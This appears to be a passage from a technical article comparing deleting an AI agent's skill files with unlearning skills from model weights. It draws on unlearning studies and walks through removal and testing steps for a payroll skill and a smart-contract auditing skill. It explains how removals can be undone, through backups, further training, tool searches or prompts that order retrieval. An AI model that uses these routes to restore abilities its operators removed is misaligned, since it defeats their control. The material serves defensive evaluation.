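Deleting a skill file works better than unlearning when the know-how exists only as text. If the model has learned the skill, unlearning is necessary because the agent can still perform it after the file is deleted. Unlearning is not enough if the file remains, since the agent can read the skill from it again.

### Six kinds of evidence

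Xu and colleagues sort the evidence for a removal into six kinds and report each separately instead of combining them into one score. The table applies them to file deletion and unlearning.

| Kind of evidence | Deleting the file | Unlearning from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy: how much of the target's influence remains | Removes private details and scripts, but not what the model already knew | Weakens what the model knows, but not what it can read |
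| Specificity: whether anything unrelated changes | Changes one known text | Can damage related knowledge |
| Utility: whether the abilities worth keeping still work | Other skills work as before | Usually a small loss, sometimes a large one |
| Robustness: whether the removal withstands attempts to undo it | Fails against anyone with a copy | Often fails against further training |
| Persistence: whether it lasts | A backup or an agent can put the file back | Later training can bring the ability back |
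| Completeness: whether the tests cover every place and route | Requires a search for copies and records | Covers one set of weights and nothing outside it |

Deletion's clearest advantage is specificity. The administrator can read the file first and see exactly what will be lost, including anything worth saving, such as the approval rule in payroll-export. The effects of changing the weights are harder to predict, though they can be fairly precise. For example, one version of ToolDelete left the success rate with the retained tools almost unchanged (73.1% before, 73.3% after) and lowered scores on general tests by one point.

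Deleted files can also return without anyone intending it. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a library in which an agent writes new skills after failing tasks. If the library retires a skill and the agent later fails without it, the agent may write it again. The library permanently excludes a skill only if it removed that skill for making the agent worse at its tasks. An unsafe skill that speeds up payroll would not meet that criterion, so a company with such a library would need its own list of forbidden skills.

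Researchers have tested some of the six much more than others. Xu and colleagues found that studies commonly measure efficacy and utility but seldom recheck the result after later changes or list every way the target could return. This leaves the least evidence on persistence and completeness, where both methods have serious weaknesses.

### Cost, speed and reversal

Anyone who administers the agent can delete a folder in seconds, though tracing the copies takes longer. Unlearning requires training data, computing power, tests and access to the model's weights, which a company doesn't have if it rents the model through an online service. In one of the experiments described below, the two stages of unlearning a 4-billion-parameter model took 0.82 and 1.97 hours on a server with four consumer graphics cards. Most companies use far larger models for agents.

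Deletion is also easier to reverse. An administrator who deletes the wrong folder can restore it from a backup, but so can an employee who wants the skill back and has access to that backup. To reverse unlearning, someone has to load a saved copy of the old weights or train the model further, although a little training is often enough.

Before deleting a skill, the company should therefore decide whether to keep a locked-away copy, which it could also use for tests, or destroy every copy for stronger protection.

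### Forgotten facts that an agent can look up

*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* shows what can happen when developers change only the weights. The researchers used negative preference optimization (NPO) to make a small model, Qwen-3-4B, forget facts about public figures. They then ran it as an agent, with and without web search and a local database of documents about famous people. The scores measure how much of the correct answer appeared in the agent's reply:

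| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.2 | 74.6 |
| After NPO | 45.8 | 68.6 |
| After NPO and Agentic Tool Unlearning | 45.1 | 47.5 |

When it could use tools, the model that had undergone NPO recovered most of what it had lost. The researchers' remedy, Agentic Tool Unlearning, trains the model further as an agent while a second model scores each run. On a question about a forgotten person, a safe refusal earns 1 point, a risky search that finds nothing loses half a point, and revealing the answer loses 2 points. On other questions, the agent earns points for correct answers and sensible use of tools, so it can't do well by refusing everything.

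The facts are still on the web, so this training mainly teaches the model not to look for them or repeat them. A user can partly counteract this through the prompt. When the prompt ordered the agent to retrieve information before answering, its score rose from 47.5 to 59.6, though the model with NPO alone reached 89.9. The score on related facts that the model was supposed to keep fell from 60.6 to 55.8. On a larger model, Qwen-3-8B, that score rose from 80.7 to 85.7, so the training doesn't always damage related knowledge. The researchers didn't test whether someone who holds the weights could reverse the effect with further training.

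The method is meant for developers who release a model and can't control which tools other people connect to it. A company that runs its own agent can control the agent's tools. If its model has unlearned payroll but the payroll-export skill is still installed, the company can delete the skill's folder, which is much easier than training the agent not to open it.

### What the Agent Unlearning Benchmark can show

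The Agent Unlearning Benchmark, introduced in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, addresses a similar question about both memory and tools. Its data come from TOFU, the collection of biographies of 200 invented authors. The researchers used three methods to make two 8-billion-parameter models forget ten of these authors. They then gave the models a memory store, a tool for searching saved web pages, or both.

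Readers need to know whether the stores contained facts about the ten forgotten authors to interpret the scores, and the researchers' descriptions conflict. They say in a figure caption that neither store held any record of the ten. But they count 200 author records and 4,000 facts in the saved web pages when describing the dataset, which would cover every author, including the ten. They also say in their discussion of the results that memory restored access to the forgotten knowledge.

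The scores fit the caption better. They measure the overlap in wording between the agent's answer and the reference answer. Adding memory raised the average score on the retained authors by about 22 points, from 34.9% to 56.8%, but on the forgotten authors by only 4 points, from 29.7% to 33.7%. If the memory store had held facts about both groups, the gains should have been much closer. The memory probably didn't contain the forgotten facts, so the benchmark is weak evidence that memory brings them back.

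The small gain could have come from information still in the weights, if the extra text in the prompt helped the model recall it. It could also have come from the scoring, which gives credit for similar wording even when the facts are missing. One question was how an author's early life had shaped their writing, and the correct answer was about their lawyer father and zoologist mother. The model mentioned neither parent's profession and still scored 22.5%.

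The results with the search tool are even harder to use as evidence of selective forgetting, because average scores fell for both groups, from 29.7% to 12.9% for the ten forgotten authors and from 34.9% to 17.3% for the retained ones. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, often returned an empty answer.

One result suggests that developers should test the whole agent. Of the three versions of Qwen3-8B, the one that scored lowest by itself on questions about the forgotten authors (16.8%) scored highest once it had memory and search (36.9%). It used search on only 0.5% of those questions, so search can't explain the rise. A developer who tested only the model would have concluded that this version had forgotten the most.

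### Clearing the records but not the weights

Deleting an agent's records without changing its weights has the opposite weakness. *Agentic Unlearning* compared the two on an agent that had trained on 100 medical exam questions and also stored them in its memory. It used a membership test, which tries to tell from a model's errors whether the model trained on a given question. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

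| What the researchers changed | Membership test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.637 |
| Memory only | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 0.583 |
| Both | 0.552 |

Clearing the memory alone made little difference, and changing both worked best. In a separate check, the agent's searches no longer returned any of the deleted records, so a company that tested only its memory system would have considered the removal a complete success.

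The agent's accuracy on the 100 questions is less informative. It fell from 89.3% to 73.0% after both changes, but the original agent scored 91.0% on questions it had never seen, so perfect removal should have left accuracy at roughly 90%. The method seems to have made the agent worse at these questions than if it had never seen them.

### A revoked skill with private details

Suppose the company moves its payroll to an outside firm and revokes payroll-export. The folder contains its customer number at the bank, the 2% threshold and the script. Nobody has trained a model on any of it, so unlearning would have nothing to remove. The company should work in this order:

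1. **Cancel the agent's bank login.** This stops uploads immediately, whatever the agent still knows. If the bank can issue a new customer number, every surviving copy of the old one becomes useless.
2. **Pause the agent's open sessions and memory.** Otherwise it could write new summaries of the skill while the administrator is deleting the old ones.
3. **List every place the skill may have reached.** This includes clerks' laptops that are currently offline, which could bring the folder back when they reconnect.
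4. **Delete the folder and everything derived from it.** The company can archive its audit logs out of the agent's reach. The system built by Shan and colleagues also writes a receipt for each deletion, which gives auditors something to check.
5. **Test the agent, and test it again later.** The second test should follow the next restored backup or the return of the missing laptops.

Xu and colleagues suggest two figures for reporting how far such a cleanup has got:

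tested = Σ wₚzₚ / Σ wₚ

passed = Σ wₚzₚbₚ / Σ wₚ

Here p is a route by which the skill could return, and wₚ is its importance. zₚ is 1 if the company has finished testing the route and 0 if it hasn't, and bₚ is 1 if the route passed. Suppose the company lists eight equally important routes and tests six, and five pass. Then 75% of the routes have been tested and 62.5% have passed. The company can't improve these figures by dropping a public registry that it doesn't control, because the registry stays on the list as an unsolved problem.

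The best comparison for the test is a second agent that uses the same model but never had the skill. An ordinary user could ask both agents for the customer number and tell both to prepare a bank file. The cleanup has worked if the first agent reveals no private details and succeeds at preparing the file no more often than the second. It may still succeed sometimes, because the model could already do some of this work without the skill.

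Someone who can open the agent's files is harder to defend against. Testers should have a colleague play this person, using a good search tool and access to every surviving record, because the agent's own search may miss some of them. Someone who has the model's weights gains nothing extra if the company is right that nobody has trained the model on the skill. To check this, the company should ask its model provider whether it trains on customers' conversations.

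### A technique the model already knew

Suppose a company wants its agent to stop looking for security flaws in smart contracts, so it deletes the agent's skill files for this work. The agent would keep about four fifths of its ability, judging by GPT-5.5's results in the audits described earlier.

The company should measure the agent's performance without the files before it decides anything. The difference between scores with and without a file can mislead, as *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper studies when a public library can stop offering a skill to a model that no longer needs it. The difference is close to zero when the model has fully absorbed the skill, but also when the model fails both with and without it. A published rule retires skills whose two scores differ by less than 0.10. When the researchers applied this rule to one model, it retired 57.5%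 of the skills for which the model failed either way.

They recommend withholding the file and looking at the score itself, and they treat a skill as absorbed if the model scores 0.8 or more. A high score might just mean that the task was easy, so they also check that the file helps at least one other model do the same task. Only 52.6% of the tasks with high scores passed this check. If a task does pass, a company that wants to remove the ability will achieve little by deleting the file.

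The company's next step depends on whom it is worried about. To stop ordinary users, it can disconnect the tools that let the agent fetch contracts and run code, and delete the skill files, since they help the agent find more flaws. Testers should then act like determined users by making many attempts, rephrasing requests and pasting contract code into the chat. If the agent still finds serious flaws in pasted code, the company also needs to filter the agent's answers or use a less capable model.

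Someone who can edit the agent's files could install another public skill or reconnect the tools, so the company has to restrict who can change these settings. Unlearning wouldn't remove that need, because a model that has forgotten a technique may still be able to follow written instructions for it.

If someone has the model's weights, only changes to those weights can hinder them. A developer who plans to release the model would first remove the skill files and any related training data, then apply unlearning, and then test the model by itself, with web search, with a skill file put back, and after further training. The ideal comparison is a model that never learned the technique, but training one is expensive. Finding flaws in code draws on the same knowledge as writing and repairing it, so thorough unlearning would probably make the model a worse programmer. For an ability this broad,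 controlling what the agent can access is likely to work better than unlearning.

### A skill that was used for months and then trained in

In the hardest case, the company used payroll-export for a year, trained it into a model's weights and now wants to remove it. The skill is in the folder, the records and the weights, so the company needs almost every kind of removal:

1. Cancel the bank login, and stop any training that uses the agent's logs.
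2. Lock away one copy of the skill file to use for tests.
3. Delete the installed copies, the memory entries and summaries, and any training data waiting to be used.
4. Remove the skill from the weights.
5. Delete or lock away older copies of the trained weights.
6. Test the agent, and repeat the tests after every later round of training.

*Agentic Unlearning* gives a reason for clearing the records before changing the weights. If the old records are still available during the update, the model may relearn from them what it is supposed to forget. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test the opposite order.

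Developers may have a better way than unlearning to carry out step 4. If they trained the skill into a separate adapter, they can detach the adapter. If they saved the weights from before the payroll training, they can restore them and repeat any later training without the payroll data. This costs more than unlearning, but the resulting model has never trained on the skill, so an attacker has nothing to recover. Unlearning is for companies that have neither a separate adapter nor the earlier weights.

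The saved weights are also useful as a standard for the test. Suppose that before the payroll training the agent prepared a correct bank file in 60 of 100 runs without the skill file and in 80 with it. After the training, it succeeds in 82 either way. The testers then try to remove the skill, and temporarily put the file back for half of their runs. These are three invented results:

| Correct files without the skill file | With the file put back | Likely explanation |
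|---|---|---|
| 82 of 100 | 82 of 100 | The skill is still in the weights |
| 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 | The agent is back to where it was before training |
| 20 of 100 | 22 of 100 | The agent has lost much more than the skill |

The difference between the two scores is near zero in both the top and bottom rows, although one removal did nothing and the other did too much, which is why Wang and colleagues distrust it. The company wants the middle row, where the agent still succeeds 60 times because the model could do much of the job before anyone trained it on payroll. If the skill were dangerous, the company might prefer the bottom row, as long as the agent's other work hadn't suffered. In every case, the testers should also check the rules one by one.

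These scores show what an ordinary user could get from the agent. Someone who can edit the agent's files could restore payroll-export from a forgotten backup, and the agent would again get 80 files in 100 right, however well the unlearning had worked. The company depends on the cancelled login and the search for copies to stop that person.

Testers can imitate someone who holds the weights by training both the unlearned model and the saved earlier version on a few payroll runs and checking whether the unlearned model improves faster. But a former employee with a copy of the trained weights wouldn't need to train anything, so step 5 matters as much as the unlearning.
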